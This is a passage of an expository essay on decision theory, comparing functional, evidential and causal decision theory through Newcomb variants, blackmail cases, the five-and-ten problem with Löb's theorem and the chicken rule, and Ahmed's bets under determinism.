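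His other objections concern FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer can predict well who will pay, and threatens 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. Paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $50,000. A policy of paying therefore costs $990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $500, so FDT recommends refusing. But someone who has already received the threat loses $50,000 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since it is too late for her to avoid the blackmail. He also imagines a demand for only $1. If exposure still costs $50,000, FDT would recommend refusing that demand only if the blackmailer threatened fewer than about one in 50,000 of those who would refuse, but Schwarz's objection applies whenever FDT recommends refusing.

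He then describes a case without a predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 50, life as a parent at 10, and never existing at 0, and there is a 90% chance that his father did whatever FDT recommends. His expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if FDT recommends having children and 0.1 × 50 = 5 if it recommends against. So FDT recommends having children, and he gets 10 by following it, while a follower of CDT in his position remains childless and gets 50.

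A commenter on the post defends FDT by asking how often such cases arise. A blackmailer who never made mistakes would never threaten anyone who followed FDT, so the costly refusal could not happen, and with a fallible blackmailer it would happen only rarely. The commenter also argues that the father's case does not work if the match is perfect, because every father must have had a father in the same position, going back forever. If the match is imperfect, FDT at least makes its followers more likely to exist.

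Schwarz answers that he never meant the predictors to be perfect. He agrees that selfish followers of FDT will often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however the problem came about. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test. In the father's case, he sees no sense in which FDT's followers do better. That seems correct if we count only people who exist, but the commenter's defence has to count the ones who were never born.

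Another reply, which a reader quotes from a discussion forum, is that the person considering the threat may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that if she refuses, she probably does. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His response is persuasive unless the blackmailer runs something like Neal's conscious simulation. The agent could then be unsure whether she is in the simulation, but CDT can take that into account too.

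Schwarz also proposes a different way to get cooperation. A follower of CDT who cares about her twin's money as much as her own will cooperate, since doing so costs her $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000. Someone with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. He would build agents like these for a world like ours, where Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises. This is sensible advice to a designer, but the prisoners in the twin dilemma are selfish by stipulation, so his proposal doesn't settle what they should do.

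### What it means for a theory to perform well

Much of this dispute is about how to compare theories. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist would not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

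Sjölander proposes an explicit measure. His model has one variable for the theory a person follows and another for her subjective model, meaning her beliefs about the population she belongs to. These two variables completely determine the act of someone who follows EDT or CDT, which is why he remarks that the smoking lesion requires people who follow neither theory.

EDT, as Sjölander defines it, maximises an average among people who perform the act, and CDT maximises the average that would result if everyone performed it. Neither average varies from person to person. It is therefore a theorem that if everyone had a correct subjective model and followed EDT, they would all choose the same act. The same holds for CDT.

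He notices "a touch of circularity" here. The averages that EDT uses describe people who have already acted, but those people are supposed to use the averages to decide how to act. His solution is that the belief comes first and causes the acts, and once everyone has acted, the belief may turn out to be true.

Sjölander compares decision theories by imagining a policy-maker who can get everyone to follow the same one, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility that would result. If each person's theory affects her utility only through her act, and everyone has the correct beliefs that her theory requires, CDT scores at least as well as EDT.

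This result depends on which beliefs count as correct. Sjölander's assumption requires the beliefs of a person who follows EDT to match the population as it is before the policy-maker intervenes. If smoking indicates the lesion in that population, the newly trained followers of EDT will all refrain because of a correlation that their training has removed. If they used figures for the new population, they would smoke and match CDT's score. EDT's lower score in the lesion case is therefore partly due to outdated statistics.

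Under Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, each person chooses the act that would give her the most utility, without considering averages. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and that each person gets a utility of 1 from her better act and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person picks her better act and the average is 1. But this result assumes that each person knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, so the theory isn't much use to Susan, who can't find out whether she has the lesion.

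In Newcomb's problem, a person's theory can affect her winnings in another way, because the predictor may respond to it. Let *x* be the money in the transparent box and *z* the possible prize in the opaque one. Followers of CDT take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT gains *x* from the transparent box and loses Δ*z* from the opaque one, so it scores higher when

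Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. Some illustrative figures show how quickly the result changes:

| Two-boxing predicted if all follow CDT | If all follow EDT | Δ | CDT's average | EDT's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 50.1% | 50% | 0.001 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | $401,000 | $500,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

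The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. A predictor could be very accurate now because age, sex and education influence both its predictions and the theory people follow. If the policy-maker then taught everyone CDT without changing those facts, the predictions would stay the same and Δ would be zero. A predictor that reads eye movements or brain activity might detect the effects of the teaching, and Δ could be large. EDT's recommendation depends on the correlation between acts and predictions, but its score depends on the causal effect that Δ measures.

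A rule that randomises could beat both theories. If the predictor predicted whichever act was more likely, a person who took both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and average $1,000,490. Sjölander gives a general condition for the best such rule. He also assumes that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same prediction, so a predictor can't favour EDT over another theory that recommends taking one box.

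Sjölander's measure makes "outperform" precise, but a supporter of EDT need not accept it as neutral. It depends on what would happen if someone imposed a theory from outside, which is already a causal question. It also gives everyone the same theory at once. His model covers only people who act independently, but if we extended the measure to the prisoner's dilemma, "always cooperate" would beat "always defect" even among strangers who reason in completely different ways. Few decision theorists would conclude from this that a selfish person should cooperate with a stranger.

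A two-boxer can also accept the whole table. It shows what a policy-maker should teach before the predictor looks at anyone. Once Vera is in front of the boxes, she can no longer choose what she was taught, and according to CDT she should still take the extra $1,000.

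## Agents who can foresee or falsify what they will do

Vera can't see into the opaque box, so her choice can't depend on what the predictor put there. If both boxes are transparent, her choice can depend on the contents, and she may choose in a way that makes every prediction wrong. Putting her decision procedure in the input model also creates a difficulty, even without a predictor. If she knows the procedure well enough, she can work out what she will do, and her other acts then have a probability of zero.

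### Transparent boxes

Vera faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other, the prize box, if and only if it predicts that she will take that box alone. Vera follows a contrary rule: she takes only the prize box if it is empty, and both boxes if it is full. If the prize box is full, the predictor expected her to take only that box, but she takes both. If it is empty, the predictor expected her to take both, but she takes only the prize box. So no predictor that works this way can be accurate about Vera, however much it knows about her.

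The contradiction appears in the graph as a cycle. Vera sees the prediction before she acts, so an arrow runs from the prediction to the act. The prediction also has to match the act, so another arrow runs back:

act → prediction → act

Causal graphs don't allow cycles, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that reading the arrows as only statistical relationships doesn't help. In the story, the prize box is full 99% of the time when Vera takes one box, but under her rule she takes one box only when the prize box is empty.

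Their repair is to make the prediction depend on her decision rule and not on her act. The predictor now fills the prize box if and only if it predicts that Vera would take one box *on seeing the million*. Arrows run from the rule to the prediction and the act, and from the prediction to the act, but nothing leads back to the rule. Every rule Vera could follow then has a definite result. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the results are:

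| If the prize box is full | If it is empty | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The contrary rule, in the last row, no longer defeats the predictor, who foresees that Vera would take both boxes on seeing the million and usually leaves the prize box empty. The best rule is in the second row. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT does better here than with an opaque box, because an agent who finds the million missing can still take the $1,000. With these figures the improvement is $10.

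EDT and CDT both recommend the third row. Once Vera has seen the million, taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there, so even under EDT she compares a certain $1,000,000 with a certain $1,001,000. Yet before seeing the boxes, a follower of either theory would commit to taking one box if the million is there, because that raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,010.

FDT and the updateless versions of EDT and CDT, which choose a rule without conditioning on observations, recommend taking one box even without such a commitment. MacDermott and colleagues explain that choosing a rule is not enough by itself. If Vera chose a rule after taking into account that the box is full, the best rule would still be to take both boxes.

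The repair makes the case consistent, but it doesn't show that FDT's advice is right. Vera can see $1,001,000, and following FDT means leaving $1,000 of it behind. The objection that it is too late to influence the prediction is at least as strong here as with the opaque box, because she already knows what the prediction was.

### Excluding the rule, or accepting that some agents can't be predicted

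In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) keeps the original link between the prediction and the act. He excludes agents whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, so Vera cannot take part if she follows the contrary rule. This exclusion does not affect his comparison of EDT with CDT, because followers of either theory take both boxes whatever they see.

The ban still permits a rule under which either prediction would come true. Suppose Vera would take one box if the prize box were full and both if it were empty. The predictor can then choose which prediction to make. Meacham assumes it is stingy and leaves the box empty, so Vera gets $1,000. Under MacDermott and colleagues' repair, the same rule is the best available and earns $990,010 on average. The two ways of making the story consistent therefore produce different decision problems.

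*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, notes that, in general, a predictor that reveals its predictions can control people by choosing among the predictions that would come true. But which predictions would come true depends on how each person would respond to them. Vera can defeat the stingy predictor by resolving to take one box even if the prize box is empty, because "both boxes" would then be a false prediction.

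Meacham needs the same ban for a betting case, which he takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Under EDT she always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she has been told she will win and loses less if she has been told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. Under CDT she ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

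Someone who backs the Red Sox when told she will win, and the Yankees when told she will lose, would make either announcement false whenever the Yankees win. Meacham excludes her too. The case depends on *every* announcement being true of the bet she actually makes, so predicting her response to just one would not be enough.

The philosopher Amanda Askell takes a third approach in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* and accepts that some agents are unpredictable. In her example, a machine predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, and researchers decide to show him the machine's prediction. Askell generalises the puzzle to three assumptions that can't all be true:

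1. Some process accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
2. Some process, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. The second process can run using the first one's prediction of it.

Different puzzles lead people to reject different assumptions. The halting problem counts against a version of the first assumption, because it has been proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In the grandfather paradox, most people reject a version of the second and say that a time traveller can't kill his own grandfather before his parent's birth. In Bob's case, Askell tentatively rejects the first. If agents are free to choose as he does, nobody can always predict them, even with full information and even if they never choose at random. She adds that this may not be very worrying, because these predictions influence the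 acts they describe.

The limit seems narrower still, because Bob only rules out a true prediction that he gets to hear. A second machine given Bob's rule and the first machine's output could predict him perfectly, provided that its prediction was kept from him. This doesn't depend on his freedom, since a lamp wired to turn off whenever the machine predicts "on" would also make the prediction false. The repaired Newcomb case makes use of this limit. The predictor forecasts only what the contrary Vera would do if the prize box were full, so she falsifies nothing when she finds it empty and takes only that box.

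### Acts with probability zero

Askell also considers a Bob who is his own prediction machine. She suggests that he might be unable to rebel if he can't help predicting his act accurately once he intends to do it. An agent with complete knowledge of its own program could make the prediction much earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will perform exactly one act, so a sufficiently accurate description gives every other act a probability of zero. To evaluate those acts, EDT has to divide zero by zero, as it did for Nora when her concern for health settled whether she took the supplement. *Embedded Agency* points out that an ideal Bayesian agent can hardly avoid this, because it is certain of every logical truth. If it knows its own source code, what the code outputs is one of those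 truths.

The obvious remedy is to add some uncertainty. No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, so perhaps no act has a probability of exactly zero. Soares and Fallenstein object with the example of an agent that almost always performs the worse of two acts and performs the better one only if a cosmic ray has damaged it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot can take a left path worth 5 or a right path worth 10. It goes right only if a cosmic ray has scrambled its circuits, which happens once in a million trips and does further harm worth −100. Both acts now have a positive probability, so EDT can evaluate them:

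- Left: 5.
- Right: 10 − 100 = −90.

The robot goes left. If it found itself on the right path, it would infer that it was damaged and, as Soares and Fallenstein say of their agent, pay a significant sum to be reset. Under CDT it would go right, because intervening on the act doesn't change the one-in-a-million chance of damage.

This is a difficulty for the response that the input model should describe the agent's own decision procedure, because the robot's model already describes it accurately. Going right is a sign of damage in this robot, but only because the robot reasons in this way. If it normally went right and went left only when damaged, the left path would be worth −95 and the right path 10, and that habit would also be self-confirming.

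In the smoking lesion case, when people smoked by accident after deciding not to, Susan could avoid the misleading correlation by conditioning on her decision instead of her act. The robot can't do this because it already knows what its undamaged program will decide. The opposite decision therefore has probability zero, and the original problem returns.

A better source of randomness is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent deliberately tries each act with some small probability. If the robot goes right on a random 1% of its trips, the probability of damage given that it goes right falls to about 0.0001. The right path is then worth about 9.99, so EDT recommends going right. The uncertainty helps because it comes from the robot's normal operation and not from a malfunction.

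Exploration has its own problems. *Embedded Agency* stresses that the agent must not be able to foresee when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. The results can also mislead, as they did for the learners in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But an agent that took this as evidence for stealing, and began to steal routinely, would never get the job.

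### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also make a self-confirming mistake without using probabilities at all. In the five-and-ten problem, it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program, and so is its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent knows both programs. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, it spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form:

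"If the agent takes $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes $10, it gets *y*."

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe because $5 is never worth more than $10.

The proof uses two facts about logic. In formal logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. And according to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes $5, it gets 5, and if it takes $10, it gets 0." Then:

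1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A long enough search will find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The environment pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. The second half of P therefore has a false "if" clause, which makes it true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the two programs, so the agent's formal system can prove it.
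6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true. But "if it takes $10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent won't take the $10, and the agent treats it as information about what the $10 would bring. This is called a spurious counterfactual. Further reasoning won't correct it, because the agent's choice makes it true. A little doubt about the situation doesn't help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still apply the same argument to the case where it does.

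A reader objects in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence isn't really maximising anything. *Embedded Agency* admits to having "slightly cheated" by making the agent take $10 by default and $5 if it finds a proof. But the problem also arises for an agent that treats the two bills alike.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies such an agent. (UDT, updateless decision theory, is a close relative of FDT.) For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it checks 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, then "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" would be provable too. The agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and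 would take the $5. So if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

The argument requires the agent to know its search order, because otherwise it couldn't infer from the existence of a spurious proof which payoff it would record. Benson-Tilsen works out what the agent does for any known order. With these two bills, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5.

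People don't have this problem. According to *Embedded Agency*, someone who is sure she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs are harmless because they only make the worse act look worse, whereas the formal agent fails because its absurd belief is about the better act.

### Repairs and what they cost

The agent could look for short proofs first. The proof that taking $10 pays 10 is short, so in the simple case the agent would find it early and take the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the environment becomes more complicated. If a more complicated program with the same payoffs replaces the environment, the spurious proof may be the shorter one.

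Another proposal uses the length of proofs to distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a version by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. In its example, one act pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other pays 5. The post argues that in such a case a statement can pass the test without intuitively being a real consequence of the act.

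The best-known repair is "playing chicken with the universe", which the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and credited to himself and Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act at once.

Under the chicken rule, no system that proves only truths can prove that the agent won't perform an act, because the agent would then perform it. The spurious argument requires a proof that the agent won't take the $10, so it fails. Slepnev shows that the agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs its program. The agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking two pays $1,000. If it could prove any other payoff for either act, it could prove that it won't perform that act, which the chicken rule prevents.

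The rule has several costs:

- Slepnev's agent needs an oracle that answers whether any given sentence is provable, which no ordinary program can do. His earlier version limited the length of proofs instead, but the limit was an arbitrary number.
- The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen adds that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code.
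- The rule doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. An agent that performs any act with a probability of zero may, in one framework, only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, despite these drawbacks, the agents he studies have no real alternative. The only search order that guarantees the best act in every such environment starts by checking, for every act, a payoff at least as high as the best possible one. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If an agent could prove it won't take the $10, it would record an enormous payoff for the $10 and take it.

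A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested imagining that a random program occasionally replaces the agent, so that no act is impossible. Slepnev answered that this works for Newcomb's problem if the same replacement happens to the agent and to the predictor's copy of it, but he doubted that it would work if the replacements are independent. An agent that expects to take both boxes would then regard taking one as an accident that affected only itself. It would conclude that the predictor's copy still chose both and that the prize box is empty, so the randomness would have removed the dependence that UDT is meant to preserve.

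An agent could reason about a stand-in instead of itself. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes constructing a counterfactual agent for each act and asking what that agent would receive. The stand-in that takes $10 does take it, so there is no false premise from which to derive a spurious proof. Benson-Tilsen agrees that something like this would evaluate the acts correctly in his simple environments, but he sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. If the agent replaces only itself with the stand-in, its twin stays the same, and the agent again has CDT's reasons for defecting.

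A more radical option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three principles, together with self-referential sentences. Applied to knowledge, the principles are roughly that an agent knows what follows from what it knows, that it knows what it knows, and that it knows whatever its logic can prove. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three, and become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. The paper offers two logics that avoid the theorem and, it argues, still describe human-like knowledge and belief. The drawback is that an agent allowed to reason about itself must give up or restrict at least one of the principles, though each looks harmless. Blocking a bad proof that the $10 is worthless also doesn't explain what an agent should suppose when it considers an act it won't perform.

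Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and selects the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. When it evaluates its own choice, it reliably finds the best policy for which an outcome is provable, since it can't select a policy that it provably doesn't select. But it can fail when it evaluates a different program. Suppose the program always outputs "Low", where "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so it is also provable that it gets 3 if it outputs "Medium", and the procedure may identify "Medium" as the program's best policy.

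They ask what it would mean for such a program to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. Herrmann's condition for control suggests that the rock is not, because no information about the payoffs would change what is written on it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is harder to rule out, because its output does depend on what it can prove about the payoffs, even though that output is just as certain as the rock's.

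## A bet on the past when every choice is determined

The five-and-ten agent's program determines which bill it takes. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world at any past time likewise together determine every later event, including everyone's choices. Each act is then perfectly correlated with the distant past, without any gene or predictor to explain the correlation.

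This makes no difference to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The past fixes both the weather and her choice, but as far as she knows, rain is compatible with either act. Ahmed made it matter by letting the payoffs depend on what the past determines.

### Suzie's two bets

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand, and so takes Bet 2. Suzie knows all this and is certain of determinism.

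| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect the distant past, so CDT gives P the same probability *p* whichever bet she considers:

- Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.
- Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past determined her to take it, P is false, and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2. Billy could repeat the offer and collect a dollar every time from anyone who follows CDT.

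CDT goes wrong because it gives weight to two outcomes that Suzie knows to be impossible. If *p* is 0.5, it values Bet 1 at $4.50, which includes an even chance of winning $10, although nobody who takes Bet 1 ever wins $10. Becoming sure that she will take Bet 1 doesn't help her, because *p* then falls to zero and CDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at −$10. She then accepts a certain loss of $1 to avoid a $10 loss that Bet 2 can't bring.

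Ahmed argues that CDT requires the two impossible outcomes in the table, although deleting them would make it agree with EDT. While Suzie doesn't know what she will do, she gives P some probability, and CDT uses that probability to weight the $10 that Bet 1 would pay. Many causal theorists follow Lewis's account of what would happen if someone acted differently. On that account, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a "small miracle", a minor violation of the actual laws, would have changed the person's decision. Bet 1 pays $10 only if such a miracle occurs, so Ahmed concludes that Suzie would be betting against laws she is certain of if she followed CDT.

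A committed two-boxer may be unmoved, since the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. After losing her dollar, Suzie can defend her choice as disappointed two-boxers do, by saying that the other bet would have been worse because P was false. Ahmed answers that even the causal theorists he asked preferred Bet 2, though they denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. He also answers that an infallible predictor is science fiction, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. The first answer rests only on conversations in seminars and pubs. The second is harder to dismiss, because a theory of rational choice should be able to guide people who hold a common view about the world.

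Ahmed also has a version for people who think that determinism would leave Suzie with no free choice. Suppose that probabilistic laws give her an 80% chance of losing if she takes Bet 1 and an 80% chance of winning if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. She can expect to lose $0.20 if she takes Bet 1 and gain $0.20 if she takes Bet 2, but CDT still ranks Bet 1 higher. This version is less damaging to CDT because it amounts to Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where two-boxers already accept CDT's recommendation.

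### Holding the past fixed, or the laws

CDT requires agents to hold fixed whatever they can't influence. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* points out that Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws of nature, but together they determine what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and still compare two acts.

On Lewis's account, if Suzie had acted differently, the past would have been the same but the actual laws would have been broken. Some philosophers hold instead that the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different all along. On that view, CDT recommends Bet 2. But Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws, combined with the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday, determine that she lowers her hand. Supposing a different past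 doesn't change what the actual past was, so the proposition has the same truth value whichever act she considers. With the original payoffs, CDT again recommends the losing bet.

Keeping the past and breaking the laws also causes trouble in a companion case about the laws themselves, which appears with Suzie's bets in Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a deterministic theory L. She must assert it or deny it, and gets 1 for saying something true and 0 for saying something false. Suppose also that she is equally likely to do either, whether or not L is true. On Lewis's account there are three possibilities:

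- L is true and the past determines her to assert it (0.45). Her assertion is true. But if she had denied L, she would have broken it, so her denial would have been true as well.
- L is true and the past determines her to deny it (0.45). Her denial is false. If she had asserted L, she would have broken it, so her assertion would have been false too.
- L is false (0.10). Only the denial is true.

Asserting L is therefore worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55. According to CDT, she should deny a theory she is 90% sure of.

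Elga argues in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* that a wide range of decision theories cannot both endorse a well-supported deterministic theory and recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that Elga's proof assumes too much about how a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) must revise her initial probabilities when she supposes an act. Fusco's solution relies on the fact that an agent's decision changes the probabilities CDT then uses.

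### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Another way to defend CDT is to deny that Suzie has a decision to make, as Jeffrey did for Newcomb's problem. Pruss (2010) argues in *Causal decision theory and determinism* that an agent who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate at all, because she would be estimating the values of two acts when one value is undefined. Joyce's 2016 version is more limited. He holds that someone has no real choice if she describes her problem using states that each entail a single act. She can still decide whether to take an umbrella, because "rain" and "dry" entail nothing about what she does.

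Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, ask why caring about what the past determines should deprive Suzie of a choice that she would otherwise have. They also describe a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

| | P (rules out act 1) | Q (rules out act 2) | R (rules out act 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
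| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain possible in every state, so this is a decision even by Joyce's standard. If P has probability 0.9, act 1 has an expected value of 90 under CDT, and the others have at most 10. But act 1 pays 100 only in the state where it is impossible, so anyone who performs it gets nothing.

Their own proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, keeps CDT's formula but changes the possibilities it covers. For each act, the agent leaves out the states in which performing that act would break the laws, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then applies the formula. Suzie leaves out P when she considers Bet 1, which gives −1, and leaves out not-P when she considers Bet 2, which gives 1. In the case above, act 1 is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each. Ordinary CDT can't leave out a state for one act alone, because giving a state a probability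 of zero removes it for every act.

Sandgren and Williamson insist that this is still a causal theory. Suzie ignores the $10 because pursuing something the laws forbid is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the laws forbid none of the four outcomes, so Sandgren and Williamson still recommend taking both boxes.

It is less clear how Sandgren and Williamson's theory applies to an agent who isn't certain. They consider an agent who is 99% confident that P determines her to take Bet 2 and that not-P determines her to take Bet 1. If she may leave out an outcome only when she is certain that it breaks the laws, she leaves out nothing and takes Bet 1, which she will almost certainly lose. A lower threshold would avoid this but would look arbitrary, and they don't choose between the two options.

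Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the theory handles Ahmed's cases, but doubts that it always recommends two boxes. Suppose Vera is sure that the past has determined her choice, and she uses states that record both the prediction and what the past determines her to do. When she considers taking one box, she leaves out every past that determines her to take both. The million is there in 99% of the remaining cases. The same procedure gives her a 1% chance of the million if she takes both boxes, so she ends up with the same probabilities as EDT.

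Sandgren and Williamson can block this by dividing the possibilities only as finely as the payoffs require, which in Newcomb's problem means using the prediction alone. Kment gives a case where that isn't enough. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Raising her hand now pays Suzie $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, lowering it pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails, and otherwise she gets nothing. She could win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so according to Kment the selective theory leaves out no possibilities. If P has a probability of 0.5, the theory's value for raising her hand is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and its value for lowering it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. But P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so raising it wins only on heads (probability 0.4) and lowering it wins on tails (probability 0.6).

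### Kment's combination of EDT and CDT

Kment proposes a more general change, in which an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws, and evaluate each act *on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts*. If she is sure that the facts determine her act, then assuming that Bet 1 is compatible with them amounts to assuming that she takes it, so she gets EDT's numbers. If she is sure that they don't determine her act, the assumption adds no information and she gets CDT's numbers. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average of the two.

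This gives the right answer for Suzie, but it changes the advice in Newcomb's problem. Someone who is certain that the past determines her choice should take one box, which is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for both. If she is certain that the past doesn't determine her choice, and thinks there is an even chance that the million is there, she should take both boxes, which are worth $501,000, compared with $500,000 for one. She should still take both if she thinks the past makes one of the choices 99.99% likely but doesn't determine it. Kment accepts this sudden change in the advice. The probability of the million, given that an act is compatible with the past, changes just as suddenly when she becomes certain of determinism.

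The weighted average moves most believers in free will towards one box as well. Let *d* be the agent's probability that the past determines her choice, and suppose that she regards each choice and each prediction as equally likely either way. One-boxing then comes out ahead when

(*d*/2) × 979,000 > (1 − *d*) × 1,000,

which is whenever *d* exceeds about 0.002. So on these figures, Kment's theory recommends two boxes only to someone who is at least about 99.8% sure that her choice is undetermined. In practice the theory is much closer to EDT than the word "hybrid" suggests.

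Kment's rule can also conflict with EDT in surprising ways. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past determines the agent to deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and the past determines her to assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and the past leaves her choice open. Asserting L is incompatible with the first possibility, so on Kment's rule her assertion has a 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 probability of being true. Denying L is incompatible with the second, so her denial has a 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 probability of being true. Kment accepts that she should deny a theory she thinks is 70% likely to be true, and finds this plausible on reflection, but it looks more like an objection to the rule.

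### Two readings of free choice

Whether decision theory should cover Suzie's choice depends partly on what free choice requires. On one reading, a free act is independent of everything outside its future. If determinism is true, no act is free in this sense.

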